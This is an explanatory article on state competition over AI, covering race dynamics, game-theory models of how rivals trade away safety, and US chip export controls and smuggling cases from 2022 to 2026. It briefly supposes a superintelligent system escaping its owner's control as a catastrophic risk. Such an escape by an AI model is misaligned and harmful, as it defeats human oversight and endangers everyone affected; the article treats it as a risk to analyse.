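# Competition between states over AI and its effects on military power, agreements and surveillance

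## What it means for states to compete over AI

Governments compete over artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect it to add to their military, economic and intelligence power. The United States and China lead the competition, and each shapes its policy on chips, energy, research and weapons partly around the other's progress. Strictly speaking, an AI race is a competition in which each state speeds up its development or use of AI because it fears a rival's lead. A government that would have bought the same systems without a rival is modernising rather than racing.

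### Why governments treat AI as a security matter

AI is a general-purpose technology, which Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) compares to electricity and the internal combustion engine. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for an intruder. Software that recognises objects in photographs can sort parcels or pick out vehicles in a drone's video. A defence ministry therefore sees a rival's lead in AI as a lead in several fields at once.

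Scharre expects AI's largest advantages to come from higher productivity in civilian use, and cites the industrial revolution as a precedent. In 1790 Europe produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures and China about a third. By 1900 Europe's share was 62 percent and China's was 6 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. This history helps explain the anxiety over AI, but it is a less reliable guide to the outcome, because nobody yet knows whether AI will spread as unevenly as steam power did.

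A few countries hold most of the inputs to AI. One input is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, need the most compute. In the Brookings Institution podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings, a Washington think tank, explained that only the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and that the rest of the supply chain runs through a handful of economies. David Edelman, a technology adviser in the Obama White House, said in the same podcast that China has more spare capacity in its electricity grid and is adding capacity faster, while American developers face long waits for new power. Edelman still bet on the United States for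 pure innovation, chiefly because it attracts researchers from all over the world. China has an advantage in robotics data because it has the largest manufacturing industry, and the robots in its factories collect data for training later robots.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers as inputs to AI through which a state can build up its own capability or damage a rival's, and cites Iran's use of drones against data centres. Its model is qualitative and assumes that AI becomes an instrument of national power, so it shows what moves are possible but does not measure how much they matter.

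Countries that don't build frontier models have to get them from someone else, as either closed or open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters (the numbers, set in training, that determine its answers) and lets customers send in requests. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it, though the developer may still keep the training data secret. Most top American models are closed, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of theirs with open weights. A government can order a company to cut foreigners off from a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. Edelman heard Europeans at the Munich Security Conference worry about depending on American suppliers, and they were no happier about depending on China. He added that some American companies run Chinese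 models despite their misgivings because the models cost about 5 percent as much as the American alternatives.

### The security dilemma

States that want only to protect themselves can still end up in a race, because the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Suppose two rival states each require an officer to approve every drone attack. One of them, afraid of being too slow, lets its drones attack without approval. The other now faces an opponent that reacts faster than any officer can, so it drops the approval step too. Neither has gained an advantage, and both have less control over how a clash might escalate. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, raised this problem in 2016 when he asked what the United States would do if its competitors' machines could "make decisions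 faster, even if they're bad".

The political scientist Charles Glaser, on whose work Scharre draws, pointed out that a state may deter an attack by making its rival less secure. But the rival's response can cancel the gain or leave both sides worse off. Even so, Glaser held that arming is sometimes the rational choice when the other side will respond. Scharre's historical example is poison gas. Fear of French research helped to spur Germany's chemical weapons programme in the First World War, and the weapons increased suffering on both sides without giving either a significant military advantage.

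States have particular trouble telling what a rival's investment in AI is for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) that civilian and military AI are often identical in function, so inspectors could tell them apart only by gaining access to a state's military and economic secrets. A government that sees a rival build a large data centre therefore has to guess its purpose. Karl Mueller adds, in the same collection, that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A mistaken belief that a rival is about to gain a disarming weapon could prompt an attack as readily as a correct one. Game theorists have also modelled the danger that rivals in a hurry neglect safety.

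### Statements and plans from 2017 to 2025

Officials and advisers set the terms of the present competition in a small number of texts and speeches.

- July 2017: China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making China the global leader in AI by 2030.
- September 2017: President Vladimir Putin of Russia said that the nation that leads in AI would "become the ruler of the world", a view that CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) described as commonplace in capitals two years later.
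- March 2021: The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, proposed investment in chip manufacturing to keep the country "two generations" ahead of China, as Salon (2021) reported.
- November 2024: The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program", after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can.
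- July 2025: The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*, in the same month in which, according to Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Trump declared that America had started the AI race and would win it.
- August 2025: China's State Council set out the "AI Plus" initiative, which Chan (2026), in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, described as a programme for bringing AI into manufacturing, health care, research, education and government services.

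China's 2017 AI plan set a goal for the country's world ranking, whereas its later AI Plus initiative aims to spread the use of AI. American policy increasingly described AI as a contest. The 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the United States to compete, but it also has a whole chapter on autonomous weapons and the risks of AI-enabled warfare. The government's 2025 AI action plan was titled "Winning the Race."

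### Whether "race" is the right word

Some American officials and company heads describe competition over AI as a contest with one winner. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, has argued that "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Transformer reported in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that Palantir and another contractor, Scale AI, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and that each won several lucrative contracts. The companies' financial interest is a reason to examine their argument closely, but it does not refute it.

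The argument is strongest if AGI would give its first owner an advantage that rivals could never undo. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that it would if the rival has nuclear weapons. He contends that AGI would give a state neither a reliable way to destroy an enemy's arsenal in one strike nor a perfect defence, because nobody could test such a system in real conditions and the enemy could use decoys, disconnect its networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade such a rival. States could still compete for much else, including markets and influence, but a country can win a share of these without winning them all.

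Scharre objects to the term "arms race" because military spending on AI is too low to fit the definition. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as simultaneous, abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations, driven by their rivalry rather than by domestic causes. By Wallace's figures, defence budgets normally grow 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but more than 10 percent, and sometimes 20 to 25 percent, during an arms race. Scharre granted that the United States and China arguably meet the other conditions. But Bloomberg Government had found only about $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of the total. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, Scharre put the share at about 1 percent and said this was "not even a priority".

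A small share can still grow quickly, and Wallace's definition depends on growth. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, by Transformer's figures, or about 31 percent a year. This proves little, because Wallace meant whole military budgets and almost any new programme grows fast from a low base. Bloomberg's figure of $5 billion is also much higher than these, which suggests that people count "AI spending" loosely.

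The request for fiscal year 2027 is harder to dismiss. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and logistics in contested areas, four times the $13.4 billion it had sought for autonomous systems a year earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The budget of one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. The total defence request was $1.5 trillion, 42 percent above the current budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Growth on that scale would easily exceed Wallace's threshold.

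There are still several reasons not to call this an AI arms race. Congress may not approve the full request, and *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reported that just $1 billion of the autonomous warfare group's money was in the base budget. Much of the rest would buy aircraft and boats as well as software, and the group's whole request is under 4 percent of the $1.5 trillion total, so AI does not explain the surge in that total. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who presented the request, justified the drone money by pointing to what the Pentagon had seen on the battlefield in Ukraine. Wallace's test also requires abnormal growth in two countries, which an American budget alone cannot show. But if autonomy counts as AI, Scharre's 1 percent figure no longer matches what the Pentagon wants to spend.

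Other researchers look at conduct instead of budgets. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, call arms race dynamics "already observable", citing the spread of battlefield-tested AI and exchanges of knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Scharre would accept much of this but uses a different term. He told Rodriguez that the American and Chinese militaries are in an "adoption competition". He said both will have roughly the same technology, and that a lead of six to twelve months for one country's laboratories matters little when militaries are five years or more behind the laboratories in using it.

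Chan objects to the word for a different reason. He thinks it hides the fact that the two countries want different things. American laboratories pursue AGI, while he says Chinese policymakers want a tool that will speed up the rest of the economy. Chinese developers put much of their effort into efficiency, for instance by designing models that activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text. They also give models away to win users, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. China's supply chains help its robotics companies, and one of them, Unitree, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

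Necessity partly explains China's approach. Chan himself traces the drive for efficiency to a shortage of capital and to American export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology may go to certain foreign users. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A laboratory that cannot get enough chips will value efficiency whether or not it wants to race for AGI. Chan also told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for attack and defence, and he compared the country's effort to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. His evidence makes a good case that Beijing ranks its aims differently from Washington, but it does not rule out fear of the United States as one of Beijing's motives.

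Edelman, who also rejects the label, goes further on this point than Chan. He thinks Americans use the idea of a race largely as a "rationalization of policy", a way to justify things they already wanted to do, and that in China the idea is "more baked into the dynamic". But he is unsure how much of China's drive the United States caused, and he suspects nobody will ever know. Edelman said Xi Jinping would have called for Chinese-made chips in any case, but might not have found the domestic support to pay for them without American restrictions.

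## Why competing states may cut safety

The security dilemma explains why rival states answer each other's moves, but not how much safety they will give up when they do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to work this out. The usual starting point for AI is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams, which could be companies or countries, race to build the first very powerful AI.

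### A race to build the first powerful AI

Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

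A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who succeeds if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Under this assumption, all n teams face the same decision and choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

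- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s to the team on average, while a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win brings a gain of se. The expected gain is εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

The gain exceeds the loss whenever s is greater than μ/(ne), so teams keep cutting until they reach

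s = μ/(ne)

or, if μ/(ne) is 1 or more, they choose full safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by departing alone.

| Teams (n) | Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Safety chosen (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

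In the model, halving enmity (e) removes the danger between two teams, but doubling the number of teams can bring it back. A wide range of capability (μ) also makes the race safer, because a team that skimps on precautions is then less likely to overtake a stronger one. Nobody knows how to measure μ or e for real AI programmes, so the directions of these effects are more reliable than the percentages.

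### What happens when teams know more

Armstrong and colleagues expected enmity (e) and a larger number of teams (n) to add to the danger, but were surprised to find that information does too. When each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of s = x/(ne − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ to overtake it, and winning would then be worth s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

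For two teams, the risk of disaster under each condition is as follows.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, teams are always safest when they know nobody's strength, including their own. Whether it is more dangerous for them to know only their own strength or everyone's depends on the other parameters. With private knowledge, a reckless team wins only if all the teams are weak, which becomes rare as capability matters more (higher μ). With public knowledge, the danger arises when the top two teams are close, which remains fairly common. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge when capability matters a lot or enmity is high, and less dangerous when both are low.

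The teams in the model learn how strong their rivals are but not how careful they are, and they have no way to promise restraint. An inspector who confirmed that a rival had kept its precautions would provide information that the model leaves out, so the model's result is not an argument against inspections.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

States can also decide whether to race at all. People who think a race is unavoidable usually think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Others think of it as a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other's choice to race or hold back. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together, and who will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others.

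*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay from 2026, shows that the same race can be either game, depending on the chance of disaster. Suppose that two equal states could build superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a disaster −90, and nothing changes if neither builds it. If the winner has a 5 percent chance of losing control of its system, the average payoffs are these, with the first state's payoff given first:

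| 5% chance of disaster | Second state holds back | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| First state holds back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| First state races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

Racing pays in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 20 percent chance of disaster the payoffs change:

| 20% chance of disaster | Second state holds back | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| First state holds back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
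| First state races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

A state that expects its rival to hold back now does best by holding back too, but it should still race if it expects the rival to race. If the rival holds back, racing stops being the better choice once its chance of causing a disaster passes 10 percent, because a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. The harm from losing doesn't affect that threshold, because a state whose rival holds back is only weighing victory against disaster.

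The two games call for different remedies. In the first, a state gains 5 by cheating even if it is certain that its rival is complying, so inspections are useless unless they trigger a penalty larger than that gain. In the second, a state's only reason to race is doubt about whether its rival will hold back. Verification, which means checking that the other parties keep an agreement, can remove that doubt and so can be enough by itself. It doesn't have to be perfect, because with the payoffs in the second table, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will.

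Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would overpower any military. But a system that strong would also threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control, and a rival that saw it coming might go to war to stop it. States that accept the assumption should therefore see their situation as a stag hunt, a game in which both sides do best by cooperating. In the paper's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. With those values, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above about 11 percent.

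Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the forum essay quotes, thinks any such agreement would be very unstable, because a state could break it and reach superintelligence before others responded. His objection is strongest if the last steps to superintelligence are fast and easy to hide. Katzke and Futerman think those steps would be hard to hide, since such a project would need the very largest data centres, but they concede that training spread over many sites would make control harder. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) is more pessimistic, on the grounds that the work goes on inside commercial clouds, where outsiders cannot easily monitor it.

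In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculated how bad a disaster would have to be for states to stop racing. They assumed, based on surveys of AI researchers, that a state which races runs a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins. They considered two equally capable states in a contest where the winner takes everything and luck plays little part. If a disaster would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. Above about 8.9 times, each would hold back even if the other raced. If the winner's advantage is only 70 percent of the maximum, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Fear of disaster has the same effect here as low enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because their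 measure of enmity, e, is how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster.

Much therefore depends on what leaders believe about these costs. Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, and cite the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. But the government actions they cite date from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration's *Winning the Race* plan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If this is right, an American sprint could prompt China to race, because in a stag hunt each side races once it expects the other to.

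### A model in which racing always pays

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) are more pessimistic in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They model each country's security payoff as its own AI capability minus ψ (psi) times its rival's capability, where ψ measures rivalry. If making AI safer slows the growth of its capability, a country that pauses falls behind, so both countries reduce safety to the lowest level they can tolerate.

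The conclusion depends heavily on the formula's omission of any cost for a disaster. If a country reaches capability 10 by racing and 8 by being careful, racing adds 2 to its payoff whatever its rival does and whatever the value of ψ. When ψ is 1.5, two careful countries get −4 each and two racing countries get −5 each, which is a true prisoner's dilemma. When ψ is 0.5, they get 4 and 5, so both do better when both race. Catalini and colleagues justify the omission by arguing that governments see defeat as an immediate threat and misaligned AI as a future one. That may well describe some governments, but it is an assumption about their priorities, and a government that came to see disaster as a nearer threat would have different payoffs.

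*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. The study, by researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, found that countries are more likely to accelerate when they think the benefit of being first exceeds the added risk. When they think the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. A later RAND study, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), found that adding catastrophic risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

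### How safety research can increase the danger

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that making a technology safer sometimes backfires when states compete over it. In their model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states.

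In one of their examples, enmity is low and one state is in the lead. If the powerful version carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster, both states deploy it immediately. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind waits, and above 20 percent the leader waits too. If engineers reduced the risk from 21 to 16 percent, both states would stop waiting. The total danger would rise, and only further improvements would bring it down again. Economists call this effect risk compensation. It is weaker between bitter enemies, who would deploy the powerful version anyway and so benefit from any improvement in its safety.

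Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the earlier model about close races. When Armstrong and colleagues let every team know every team's capability, a narrow lead makes the winner reckless. Stafford and colleagues argue that a close race between bitter enemies can be safer, because a state that has caught up can match its rival's performance with a version it understands well. The dangerous state is one that is behind, desperate and still able to win if it gambles. Roussel and colleagues found a similar case, in which a confident leader pauses while the state behind it races. It is hard to say which account suits AI better, so a government deciding whether to help a lagging country catch up or hold it back should not rely on either one alone.

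### How well the assumptions hold

All these models assume that more safety means less speed or performance, which is clearly true in some cases. Stafford and colleagues cite President Eisenhower, who let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without asking first. This made a quick defence more certain, but Eisenhower knew that it also made an accidental nuclear war more likely. In *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the Armstrong model, one participant objected that developers need some kinds of safety for their AI to work at all. An army, for example, has no use for a drone that attacks its own troops. The models fit best where a precaution protects people other than the buyer or guards against a rare catastrophe, and they fit poorly where it makes the product more reliable.

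The assumption that the winner takes all is weaker. Katzke and Futerman adopt it for the sake of argument, but say it requires a sudden leap in military power that would also defeat nuclear deterrence. If AI improves gradually, other states can keep up. Abraham and colleagues give the country that comes second a positive payoff, since it can adopt the technology later. A smaller prize reduces the temptation to cut corners, but it also undermines the idea that only the winner's precautions matter. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state that lost the race might still build its own system, which could also be unsafe.

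States don't act as single players, either. Abraham and colleagues assume that companies follow their government's strategy, and Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party also has elections to win. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which races broke out between companies alone, between companies with state backing and directly between states. Direct contests between states occurred in a large minority of games and often required a government to nationalise its AI companies. If two countries each contain three competing laboratories, n could be 6 instead of 2, which would lower the safety level at μ = 1 and e = 1 from 0.5 to about 0.17. There is presumably less enmity between laboratories in the same country, which would reduce the effect. But commercial competition could produce much of the carelessness that people blame on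 rivalry between states.

### Three predictions

The models disagree about a good deal, but together they support three predictions that one can hold against events.

1. Rivalry speeds up deployment. States should put AI systems into use earlier than they would without a competitor, and before they fully understand them. Officials' talk of a race is weak evidence for this. A change of schedule that follows a rival's advance is better evidence.

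2. Rivalry weakens safeguards. States, or companies under pressure from them, should drop tests, approval steps or limits on use that slow them down. The prediction fails if they keep costly safeguards in the face of a strong rival, or if they drop them for reasons that have nothing to do with one.

3. Rivalry makes agreements hard to reach unless the parties can check compliance. States should prefer promises that cost them little, or limits on things that outsiders can observe. Inspections can expose military secrets, and Katzke and Futerman cite a study by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman which found that this is the main reason arms control is rare. There may be a way around this. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a bargain in which the leading state shares some of its technical knowledge and the lagging state gives up one kind of technology. Neither needs an outside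 enforcer, because each loses something if the deal collapses, though the leader would still have to notice that the other side had broken it.

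## American chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The United States has tried to slow China's AI mainly by limiting the chips that Chinese companies can buy. It imposed its first broad controls in October 2022, and since then it has tightened them, loosened them and tightened them again. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence and who gets one.

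### The rules of 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for sending advanced AI chips to China and announced that it would refuse most applications. It also restricted the machines China would need to make such chips, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce the most advanced chips. The controls covered foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Without that provision the controls would have achieved little, because Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, has them made in Taiwan.

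The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) said that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its citizens. It also cited China's 2017 goal of leading the world in AI. Three weeks before its release, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. BIS probably would not have written these controls if it had not seen China as a rival. It restricted whole classes of chip, rather than only sales to military buyers, partly because China's policy of merging civilian and military research made the two hard to tell apart.

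The first version of the controls covered only chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections and nearly the same processing power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed more than 100 chips to explain the changes BIS made in October 2023. BIS replaced the test of connection speed with criteria based on processing power, processing power per square millimetre, and whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. The per-area measure was meant to stop Chinese companies from buying large numbers of weaker but modern chips.

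The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the controls to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of approval for buyers in most of the added countries, unless their parent company was in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A French company could therefore expect a licence for its data centre in Saudi Arabia, but Alibaba would probably be refused one.

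In December 2024 BIS targeted what China needs to make its own AI chips. The agency added controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

### How BIS measures a chip

The main measure in these rules is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by length puts the speeds on the same scale. If a chip can work at several lengths, its TPP is the highest of the results.

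The calculation has one trap. Nvidia (2023) lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but a footnote adds that this is "with sparsity", meaning that the chip skips some calculations in which a number is zero. CSET explains that TPP counts performance on dense data, where the chip has nothing to skip. In its data sheet for the H100, which has the same top speed, Nvidia notes that the figures are half as high without sparsity. So the H200's TPP is

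3,958 ÷ 2 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figure gives the same answer, since the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long.

| | 8-bit operations a second (trillions, dense) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | 8,000 |
| Upper limit for case-by-case review, January 2026 | | 21,000 | 6,500 |

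Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a full licence, and lighter controls on chips of the H20's density started at 2,400, just above the H20's TPP. The H20 has 15 percent of the H200's TPP but 83 percent of its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from memory. Bandwidth matters a great deal when a model is in use because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly as it writes an answer. The H20 was therefore good for running large models, though poor for training them, and TPP alone does not reflect this difference.

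### The AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf deals

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip controls worldwide. Close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes would have remained shut out, and most other countries would have faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The rule was meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries.

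American chip companies objected to the rule, as did some of the governments facing limits under it. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not remove the text until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm alert, describes a long period in which companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

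The Trump administration preferred to bargain with governments one at a time. In May 2025 Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Nvidia agreed to sell an initial 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a Saudi state company, and the UAE and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42, an Emirati AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced chips each.

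Washington could ask for such promises because the 2023 revision had extended the licence requirement to both countries. G42 had set a precedent by removing equipment made by Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Supporters of the deals argued that the Gulf states would buy from Huawei if the United States refused them, but Huawei had little to sell at the time. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most would stay in China. The argument was therefore more plausible for later years than for 2025. Even without rivalry with China, Gulf governments with cheap energy and a great deal of money would have wanted American chips, and Nvidia would have wanted to sell them. The rivalry mainly affected the terms of the sales and the case officials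 made for approving them.

### The reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and the company warned investors that it could lose $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. The requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speeds, closing the gap left by limits based on total processing performance (TPP). Three months later the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from the sales.

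The trade dispute had changed between April and July, while the chip stayed the same. China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and many other products, and the two governments had been negotiating their release. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the H20 decision to those negotiations. He also argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia, which had an obvious interest in the sales, had been making a similar argument for months.

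On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. The H200 has more than six times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried out the decision in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Officials would now judge applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls below both limits, while Nvidia's next generation of chips exceeds them.

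To qualify, an exporter has to meet a long list of conditions:

- It must show that the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or take factory capacity away from chips meant for such customers.
- The total TPP of a model that it sends to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States.
- An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test a sample from each shipment.
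- The buyer may not be a military or intelligence user, and the exporter must describe how the buyer will keep such users from reaching the chips remotely.

Because the limit is half of American sales, it rises with them regardless of how much compute would be dangerous in Chinese hands. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. Oddly, an application to send H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in China gets a case-by-case review, while one for the same company's data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. The case-by-case review covers only chips shipped from the United States. This suited the government's plan to collect its 25 percent, which it did through a tariff on chips passing through the country on their way to foreign customers.

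Fear of a rival explains only part of these changes. The Biden administration wanted to deny China compute. The Trump administration sometimes shared that aim, but it also wanted Chinese rare earths, revenue and a market for American companies. In Washington, supporters and opponents of chip sales to China both justified their positions by citing competition with it.

### Smuggling

Chinese buyers have also obtained chips without licences. The day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department disclosed that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to helping export, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. A few weeks earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with sending 400 of Nvidia's older A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In March 2026, prosecutors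 in New York charged three people connected to an American server maker. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, that many of these had gone on to China, and that the defendants had set out dummy servers for inspectors to find.

Such cases show smugglers' methods but not how many chips they move. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. This wide range makes it hard to judge how well BIS enforces its rules.

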